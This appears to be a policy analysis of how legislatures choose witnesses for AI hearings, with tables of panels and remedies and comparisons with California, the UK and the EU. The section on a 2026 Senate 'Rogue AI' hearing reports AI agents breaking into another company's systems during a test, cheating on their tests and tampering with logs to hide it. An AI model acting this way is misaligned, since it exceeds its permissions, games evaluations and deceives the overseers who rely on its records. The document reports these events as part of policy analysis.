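The chair, Frank Lucas, opened by asking how Congress could support AI innovation in the national interest. According to the printed record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lucas himself raised both AI's promise of great benefits and the competition with China. He compared AI with electricity and warned that nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were in China. Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member, said that regulation might be necessary but concentrated on research, training and access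 to computing power, the committee's usual business.

On 17 May, the day after Altman's hearing, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI and copyright. Its five witnesses included a songwriter, a photographer and the president of a composers' society. No AI company testified. Members asked whether developers should need permission to train models on other people's work, a question that had taken up only a small part of the Senate hearing. The witnesses were different because the subject was copyright, which was one of the subcommittee's responsibilities.

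### Four executives in May 2025

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Altman testified with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud computing company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, wanted light regulation. The witnesses mostly discussed chips, electricity, skilled workers and competition with China.

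Altman's new view of prior approval was a clear but incomplete reversal. In 2023 he had already warned that an agency might slow American companies enough to help China. Smith had supported licensing in September 2023, so two of the four witnesses had once backed a remedy that was now barely on the agenda. With no critic on the panel to ask them what had changed, it was up to the senators to do so.

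The panel is better evidence of what Cruz, the chair, wanted than of what changed Altman's mind. Cruz had opposed European-style rules before he chose the panel, and President Trump had withdrawn his predecessor's main order on AI in January. Altman therefore had little reason to propose a licence that neither man would support, regardless of who else testified.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

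At the same hearing, a senator asked Altman about a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not pass broad AI regulation. Altman said he was not sure what that meant, but he liked the idea of one light-touch federal approach. He also said it would be hard to comply with 50 sets of rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period moratorium" a year earlier.

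Three days later, House Republicans released text for their budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on 14 May, and one of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May. The witnesses were Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, Adam Thierer of R Street, an investor, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who opposed the ban. This was a paired panel with a capable critic, but she spoke too late to affect the committee's text. The House passed the bill by one vote the morning after the hearing.

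Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted no. A hearing before the markup might have alerted her, but the text was public for more than a week, and she could have missed a hearing just as easily.

Senators tried to save the ban by linking it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years. Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, agreed to the shorter version but later withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general of both parties, Republican governors and children's groups had campaigned against it, mostly through letters and calls. No state official had sat on either May panel.

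Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so the companies still lacked the uniform federal rule Altman had asked for.

### Parents, former employees and the bills that followed

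On 16 September 2025 a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley heard from three parents. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion service. A mother from Texas testified under the name Jane Doe. All three had sued the chatbot companies. Experts from the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also testified, but no AI company did.

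Six weeks later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. The parents' accounts gave the bill its public justification, but Common Sense Media had argued since April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, and Hawley had been investigating Meta's chatbots since August. The hearing probably had more effect on how fast the senators moved and how much attention they got than on the remedy.

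Companies and regulators reacted even sooner. Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots. A few hours before the parents spoke, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and add protections for teenagers. The lawsuits had also put pressure on OpenAI, so it is hard to know how much the hearing contributed.

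The Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired in 2023 and 2024 heard from people with first-hand experience of AI companies at its last AI hearing of 2024. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board, supported stronger protection for employees who report dangers. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the full committee, introduced a bill to provide it. But Grassley had championed whistleblowers for decades and had questioned OpenAI about its confidentiality agreements a month before Saunders testified.

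### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a security test, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hawley then gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 September, a day before the deadline, he held a hearing called "Rogue AI" and said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

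He used a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee named for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its jurisdiction over AI agents was not obvious, which fits the idea that chairs use hearings without a bill to claim jurisdiction over new subjects.

Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that five witnesses testified. One was Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the break-in. He told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents had developed ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs.

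In 2023 Marcus could only point to what outsiders did not know about OpenAI's models, but Painter had his own evidence about what had happened inside a company's test. The senators therefore missed fewer facts because of Altman's absence than they would have three years earlier, although nobody could say what OpenAI had known at the time or which new rules it would accept.

The other witnesses suggested a range of remedies:

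- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, wanted lawmakers to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.
- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recommended independent evaluations throughout development. He also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to inspect models' reasoning.
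- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, asked for better information sharing and a clear federal contact during attacks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about AI systems taking charge of building their successors, but senators spent part of the hearing on competition with China. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. No AI developer was on the panel, which is further evidence that senators do not need executives present to bring up competition with China.

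LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that members also wanted advice on protecting government computers. That broader interest soon led to more hearings. On 1 December, a House subcommittee met to discuss how AI was "Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery", according to the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) announced a hearing on responding to cyber incidents that involve AI. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, covered a House hearing on hacks by AI agents, at which Democrats signalled investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

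A House Homeland Security subcommittee has scheduled another hearing for 10 December. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists the witnesses as executives from two security companies, the head of an industry coalition and a fellow of the AI Now Institute. No developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones) is on the list. One of the executives heads Dragos, which will have supplied a witness to both chambers within three months. Security companies know a lot about attacks, but they also sell the defences that lawmakers might require.

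### Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 about whether smugglers had taken his company's advanced chips to China. He appears to have been the only witness, since neither CBS News nor *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) mentions another.

Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had followed the export rules. Much of the nearly four-hour hearing concerned his relationship with the former head of a Singapore company, who has been accused of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had never seen any sign of such ties. Katie Britt, a Republican, suggested that he had been arrogant, and another Republican, Pete Ricketts, called for subpoenas for Nvidia's board.

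Elizabeth Warren's questions were more informative. President Trump had said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct, and Warren wanted to know whether it had looked for any. She asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he replied, "Not that I recall." A smuggling investigator or an export control official on the panel could have said more. House members had questioned Huang in private for over 11 hours two days earlier, so lawmakers had earlier testimony to compare with his answers.

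After the questions, Thom Tillis, a Republican, moved to authorise a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department runs export controls. The committee approved the motion by voice vote. The subpoena applies only if Lutnick fails to appear on 17 December, and it may work without anyone having to serve it, since he wrote online on the day of the vote that he would attend. The vote was unusual because a committee led by the president's own party was threatening to subpoena a member of his cabinet.

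### The panel table for AI

The table covers the most relevant hearings and counts investors as corporate witnesses. In the September 2026 row, METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project count as think tanks. If they counted as nonprofits, that panel's type diversity would be 0.56.

| Date and committee | Witnesses and their types | Type diversity | Remedies proposed | Federal legislation in the next twelve months |
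|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2019, House Science | An executive; an academic; a nonprofit founder; a federal laboratory scientist | 0.75 | Limits on facial recognition; research and standards | National AI Initiative Act introduced |
| 16 May 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Two executives; an academic | 0.44 | Licences; an agency; audits; rules for risky uses | Blumenthal–Hawley framework; no regulatory law |
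| 22 June 2023, House Science | Three researchers; an executive; an investor | 0.48 | Research funding; shared computing; support for outside testing | Bill for a shared research resource introduced |
| 25 July 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | An executive; two academics | 0.44 | Testing and audits; an agency; secure chip supplies; recalls | Blumenthal–Hawley framework; no regulatory law |
| 12 September 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Two executives; an academic | 0.44 | Licences; emergency brakes for risky uses; firm limits on design | No regulatory law |
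| 8 May 2025, Senate Commerce | Four executives | 0 | One light federal approach; more energy and chips | House passed a ban on state AI laws; Senate removed it |
| 21 May 2025, House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | A trade association official; an investor; two think tank experts | 0.63 | A ban on state AI laws; keeping state protections | House passed a ban on state AI laws; Senate removed it |
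| 16 September 2025, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Three parents; a nonprofit expert; a professional association expert | 0.56 | Age checks; limits on companion chatbots; safety testing | GUARD Act introduced |
| 30 September 2026, Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | An academic; three researchers from AI research groups; an executive | 0.32 | Strict liability; independent evaluations; monitoring | Too early to judge |
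| 3 December 2026, Senate Banking | Jensen Huang of Nvidia (executive) | 0 | None; senators focused on smuggling | Too early to judge |

Witnesses on panels with low type diversity sometimes disagreed. The September 2026 panel scores lower on type diversity than the May 2023 panel, but it offered senators more distinct remedies.

### Whether witnesses' ideas reached the 2026 proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the news site Transformer. They are the FRONTIER Act, led by Democratic Representative Lori Trahan; the MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none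 would override stronger state laws.

| Remedy | Proposal | Witness who supported something similar | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Altman and Marcus, May 2023 | The Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
| Government evaluation of models | All three | Altman and Marcus, May 2023; Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Blumenthal's opening statement in May 2023; S. 2938 |
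| Power to block dangerous models | All three | Altman, Marcus and Stuart Russell, 2023 | Rules for medicines and other products |
| Government evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI | None exactly; Hobbhahn wanted evaluation throughout development | Examiners whom regulators station in large banks |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions against others | SAFE AI | Ohm, September 2026 | Blumenthal and Hawley since 2023 |
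| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI | None exactly; Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both witnesses in July 2023, had signed a letter asking for a pause | The letter itself, from March 2023 |

Most of these remedies had support from a witness, but witnesses were seldom the only or first source. Approval before release has the clearest connection to testimony, but Altman, its best-known early supporter, had turned against it by 2025. This suggests that a proposal can outlast its sponsor's support once lawmakers have adopted it.

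The "kill switch" is a similar case. In July 2023 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that AI systems should have one that operates if they break into other computers or copy themselves. A House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require AI companies to include a switch that a person can activate. Solender reports that Lieu was promoting the bill again in September 2026, after AI agents had done roughly what Russell described. The term is common, so Lieu could have got it from somewhere other than Russell's testimony.

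Events outside hearings gave the 2026 proposals most of their momentum. Solender connects the new bipartisan efforts to public warnings by current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking incidents in their request for a vote. On 16 September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026) announced a joint appeal for action. But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had warned against burdensome rules, and Trump had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that a law could be slow to pass.

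Democrats will control the Senate's committees from January 2027, and some in the party have suggested a new committee for AI. In a letter about the choice of majority leader, published on 19 November, John Hickenlooper proposed considering a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn had discussed that danger at Hawley's hearing seven weeks earlier, though Hickenlooper credited only "AI experts". Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee in the House. Such committees would have their own chairs and witness lists, which could reduce the control that Commerce and Judiciary have over the subject.

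Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has promised that one of her first hearings will be about AI's risks. At her request, the Government Accountability Office secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four produced plans for terrorist attacks in the United States, according to VoteWiser's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The same report includes the companies' written responses, which mostly say that they are still improving their safeguards. If Hassan invites their executives, senators will be able to question them about independent test results.

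## Other ways to choose whom lawmakers hear

The chair of a congressional committee controls most witness invitations. In California's legislature, supporters and opponents of a bill get equal time, and the chair has much less say over who testifies.

### Equal time in California

At a bill hearing in California, each side may present two main witnesses for two minutes each. Thomas Umberg, a committee chair in the state Senate, set out this rule in a transcript published by the news organisation CalMatters. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee opened a hearing in April 2025 with almost the same instructions (CalMatters, 2025). Everyone else at the microphone may give only their name, organisation and position. People in the Capitol call these speakers "me toos". Since 2023 they have had to attend in person (Sabalow and Poschman, 2025). Groups can also send letters, and one committee asked for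 them by noon on the Thursday before the hearing (California State Senate).

The lawmaker who wrote the bill usually picks the two supporters, and the opponents normally agree among themselves who will speak for them. This makes it hard for a chair to leave out one side. But a researcher who supports half of the bill or a group that wants a different remedy has no natural place on the panel. Equal time can also create false balance when most experts agree.

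A witness can say about 300 words in two minutes. Marc Berman, who chairs an Assembly committee, told Sabalow and Poschman that some bills attract over 100 speakers and that the limits are an attempt to be fair to everybody. Micheli (2025), a Sacramento lobbyist, would allow three or four main witnesses to speak for four or five minutes each. If each side had three witnesses speaking for four minutes each, testimony on 20 bills would take eight hours, compared with less than three hours now.

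### SB 1047 and SB 53

Two AI bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, went through this procedure in consecutive years. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and to be able to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue developers.

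The bill's most important changes seem to have come from outside the hearings. In July 2024 the AI company Anthropic sent Wiener a letter asking for amendments. In August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed a planned state agency for advanced models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had requested both changes. A detailed letter from a company can influence a bill far more than a two-minute statement at a hearing, and the company's opponents get no equal right to reply.

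Both chambers passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether developers used them in risky settings. He then asked three experts to lead a working group on advanced AI. One was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. Her company had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had also opposed it.

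The working group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished its report in June. It recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener added similar transparency rules to his new bill, SB 53, in July, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Unlike SB 1047, it has no shutdown requirement.

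The hearing rules were the same in both years, so they cannot explain why SB 53 passed and the earlier bill failed. SB 53 was milder, Anthropic endorsed it, and it followed advice from a working group chosen by the governor. That group, which was not part of the legislature, is the most likely of all the witnesses and advisers to have influenced the final text.

### The AI Insight Forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, decided that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and three other senators held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. VentureBeat reported that he wanted "the best of the best" to talk to one another while senators and staff listened. At the first forum, only Schumer and his three co-hosts were to ask questions, according to Axios (2023).

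*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the guests at nine forums, which had 165 places in total. About 60% of the 22 guests at the first forum, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, came from well-known technology companies. Later lists were more varied. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from universities. Five of the 15 guests at the forum on work led or represented unions. But Miller counted only two civil liberties groups and one union among the 21 guests at the last forum, on national security. Most of the rest came from technology and defence.

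Fewer senators attended as the guest lists broadened. More than 65 came to the first forum, which had the most famous executives. Only two joined the four hosts at the eighth, on catastrophic risks, and five joined them at the ninth. Most senators therefore missed the more varied panels.

Mike Capps, the head of an AI company, attended the seventh forum. He said that the senators asked strong questions and that nobody was trying to create a television moment (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*). He saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. As a guest, Capps was not a neutral observer, but his account fits Park's finding that members grandstand more when a hearing gets more attention.

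Park's model also predicts that members will invite fewer advocates when they benefit less from publicity. The forums' guest lists are a poor test of this prediction. Academics made up a larger share of guests than researchers usually do of witnesses at congressional hearings, but most of the other guests represented a company, a union or a cause. The forums also got publicity, since reporters waited outside and Schumer's office announced who was coming.

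The private format also had drawbacks. Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". With no public transcript, outsiders had to rely on written statements and what guests chose to tell reporters. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked all 17 guests how likely they thought it was that AI would cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Nobody outside the room can check his account or compare the answers with what the same people say later. By contrast, Altman's change of mind on licensing is well documented because he testified in public both times.

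In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap for AI policy. It proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation and contained few explicit limits on the technology, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The figure came from a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Schmidt was one of only two people to attend two forums, but the commission had published the figure in 2021, so it did not come from the forums.

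*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects responses from critics, including several forum guests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who attended the second forum, said that guest after guest had asked for broad research on AI's effects on society, but that the roadmap funded narrow technical work. Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times in its 30 pages. IBM's chief executive, however, praised the roadmap.

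Inviting critics evidently did not lead the hosts to adopt their proposals. Schumer had made innovation central to his plans in June 2023, before any guest spoke. The heads of the AI Now Institute called the forums a stalling tactic. This accusation is hard to prove, because committees could still write their own bills, and Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework five days before the first forum.

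### A roundtable and a private briefing in 2026

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. A roundtable is not a formal hearing, so the minority has no right under the House rules to call its own witnesses, and participants do not have to file the usual disclosure forms.

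*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that members of both parties spoke openly about their fears at an informal subcommittee roundtable. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's top Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits. Reporters could quote the members, so the informal setting may explain their frankness better than secrecy does. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank and had been a guest at one of Schumer's forums, did not think AI would kill everyone but wanted serious government funding for safety research. The discussion also covered deepfakes, the war with Iran and how districts could attract AI companies, and this range of subjects left the subcommittee with little material for a specific bill.

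Bernie Sanders's briefing for senators on 16 September was private and had a narrower purpose. Sanders, an independent senator who had already proposed a pause in AI development, invited three speakers, according to Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers;
- Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI;
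- Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Any senator can arrange such a briefing without a chair's permission, so it is useful to members of the minority. The organiser can also leave out the other side entirely. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at Sanders's briefing (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). But those companies had other ways to reach senators. In July, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had arranged to meet Senator Mark Warner, whose office would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

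A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Given his earlier proposal, Sanders probably chose speakers who supported what he already wanted. Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally getting through to lawmakers and called for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026). However, senators from both parties were already preparing a separate safety bill before the briefing (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

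Two weeks after Cotra's private briefing, Chris Painter of METR described the break-in at Hawley's public hearing. People may speak more frankly in private, but only Painter's account went into a public record that companies could dispute and other lawmakers could cite.

Avoiding hearings can also let opponents object to the process. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI safety board by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it. He disliked the board's powers, but also said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

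### Select committees in the United Kingdom

Select committees in the House of Commons examine the work of government departments. They usually have 11 members from several parties, and opposition MPs chair some of them. A committee normally begins an inquiry by inviting anyone to send written evidence. It then chooses a much smaller number of people to question in person.

Geddes (2018), in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, observed committees for 14 weeks, conducted 43 interviews and classified all 3,225 witnesses at 1,238 sessions in 2013–14. The table shows his counts beside Ban and colleagues' figures for Congress. The categories do not match exactly, and select committees spend more time on departments than on bills.

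| Type of witness | US Congress, 1960–2018 | UK select committees, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| National and local government, including public bodies | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Universities and think tanks | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| Companies | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% | 2.1% |

Apart from the larger share of officials, the two lists look surprisingly similar. Only 13 of the UK witnesses were service users or members of the public. A quarter of the UK witnesses were women, almost the same share as Berry and Kippin's *Parliamentary select committees* found among 583 witnesses in a single month. Among witnesses from outside government and the public sector, 47% came from London. Three quarters of the university witnesses came from the Russell Group, an association of large research universities.

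An open call for written evidence has not produced an equally open witness list. Several MPs told Geddes they had no time to read hundreds of submissions, so staff do most of the reading. Committees also need speakers who perform well and can come at short notice, and members want a balance of political views. One MP said choosing witnesses mattered because the committee wanted to get a certain "flavour" across. Geddes adds that some imbalances begin outside the committees. If most senior executives are men, a committee that asks for chief executives will mostly hear from men.

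More is known about the influence of committees than about that of their witnesses. Benton and Russell, whose work Geddes cites, studied seven committees between 1997 and 2010 and found that the government accepted 40% of their recommendations. It accepted 55% of recommendations for small changes but only 14% of those for large ones. Ministers may have planned some of the small changes anyway, so even these figures could overstate the committees' influence.

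The rules for calling witnesses seem to matter. Pedersen, Halpin and Rasmussen's *Who Gives Evidence to Parliamentary Committees?* compared the UK, Denmark and the Netherlands and found that these rules and the committees' agendas affected which types of groups took part and how much a few active groups dominated. With only three countries, it is difficult to separate the effect of the rules from that of other national differences.

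### Hearings in the European Parliament

Committees in the European Parliament also hold hearings with outside experts, whom the political groups usually choose by negotiation. More parties therefore have a say than in Congress, but an organization without allies in any of them may still struggle to be invited.

Coen and Katsaitis (2018), in *Between Cheap Talk and Epistocracy*, studied everyone who took part in three committees' hearings from 2009 to 2014. They found a core of "gatekeepers" who represented the main interests in each field. Research organisations had a special kind of access, as experts whose presence made debates less political. In the US House, by contrast, members grandstand more when they question researchers. The contrast is only suggestive, because the study measured access and not how members spoke.

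*Legislative efficiency and political inclusiveness* (Coen and Katsaitis, 2019) reports that business does not dominate across the Parliament's committees. Coen and Katsaitis argue that the balance between private and public interests depends on the procedure a committee is using, because each procedure gives the committee a different kind of authority. Similarly, Ban and colleagues found that the mix of witnesses in the House changes once there is a bill. Neither European study measured whether the people who spoke at hearings changed the law, and companies may get what they want through private meetings with members.

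### Proposed changes

One proposal is to make witnesses disclose private funding, which the general House rule does not cover. The House Armed Services Committee already asks about defence contractors' money, so wider disclosure is practical. Such disclosure would have helped senators judge the industry's scientists at the 1965 tobacco hearings. The evidence that members would use the information well is weaker, and they might quote it against witnesses they already disliked. Small charities would have more forms to fill in, and some donors would lose their privacy. Requiring disclosure only above a minimum amount, such as $10,000, would reduce both problems, but committees would still have to check the forms.

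Chairs could also publish a short reason for each invitation and name the party that proposed the witness. At present, outsiders have to guess who invited whom, as with the crypto panels. Publishing this information would take very little effort and would help researchers separate the effect of testimony from the chair's earlier plans. Nobody has shown that it would change who is invited. Chairs could give the same uninformative reason, such as "recognised expert", for every witness, and naming the proposing party could make the other party less willing to trust a witness whom both might have trusted.

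An open call would address the habit of inviting people whom staff already know. The British evidence suggests that open calls bring in more information but few new witnesses, so a committee would probably have to reserve a place on the panel for someone who responded. Staff would also need time to read the responses, and *Good Evidence* (Geddes 2023) found that the growing volume of evidence was already straining committees' staff and resources, according to a University of Edinburgh summary. Fake submissions are another risk. At Schumer's forum on elections, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice recalled that bots had sent a US regulator millions of comments from invented people in 2017, and he warned that newer AI could make this worse.

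Hiring more staff would help committees read submissions and test witnesses' claims. PSA Parliaments (2018) criticises British committees for collecting claims and counterclaims that they lack the staff to assess. In the US, the fall in research witnesses after 1995 coincided with staff cuts, which supports the proposal but does not show how many extra staff would make a difference. Salaries would be a permanent cost. The majority party also controls most committee hiring in Congress, so a chair who wants advocates as witnesses could use new staff to find better ones.

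Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would give members of both parties technical advice that did not depend on the chair's staff. At its old size, the office would probably cost over $40 million a year. It would overlap with the Government Accountability Office's science team, so expanding that team might be cheaper. The House of Commons has had a science and technology office for decades and still relies heavily on familiar witnesses, which suggests that such an office does more to help lawmakers understand testimony than to change whom they invite. A revived office would need support from both parties to last, since a new majority could cut its funding again.
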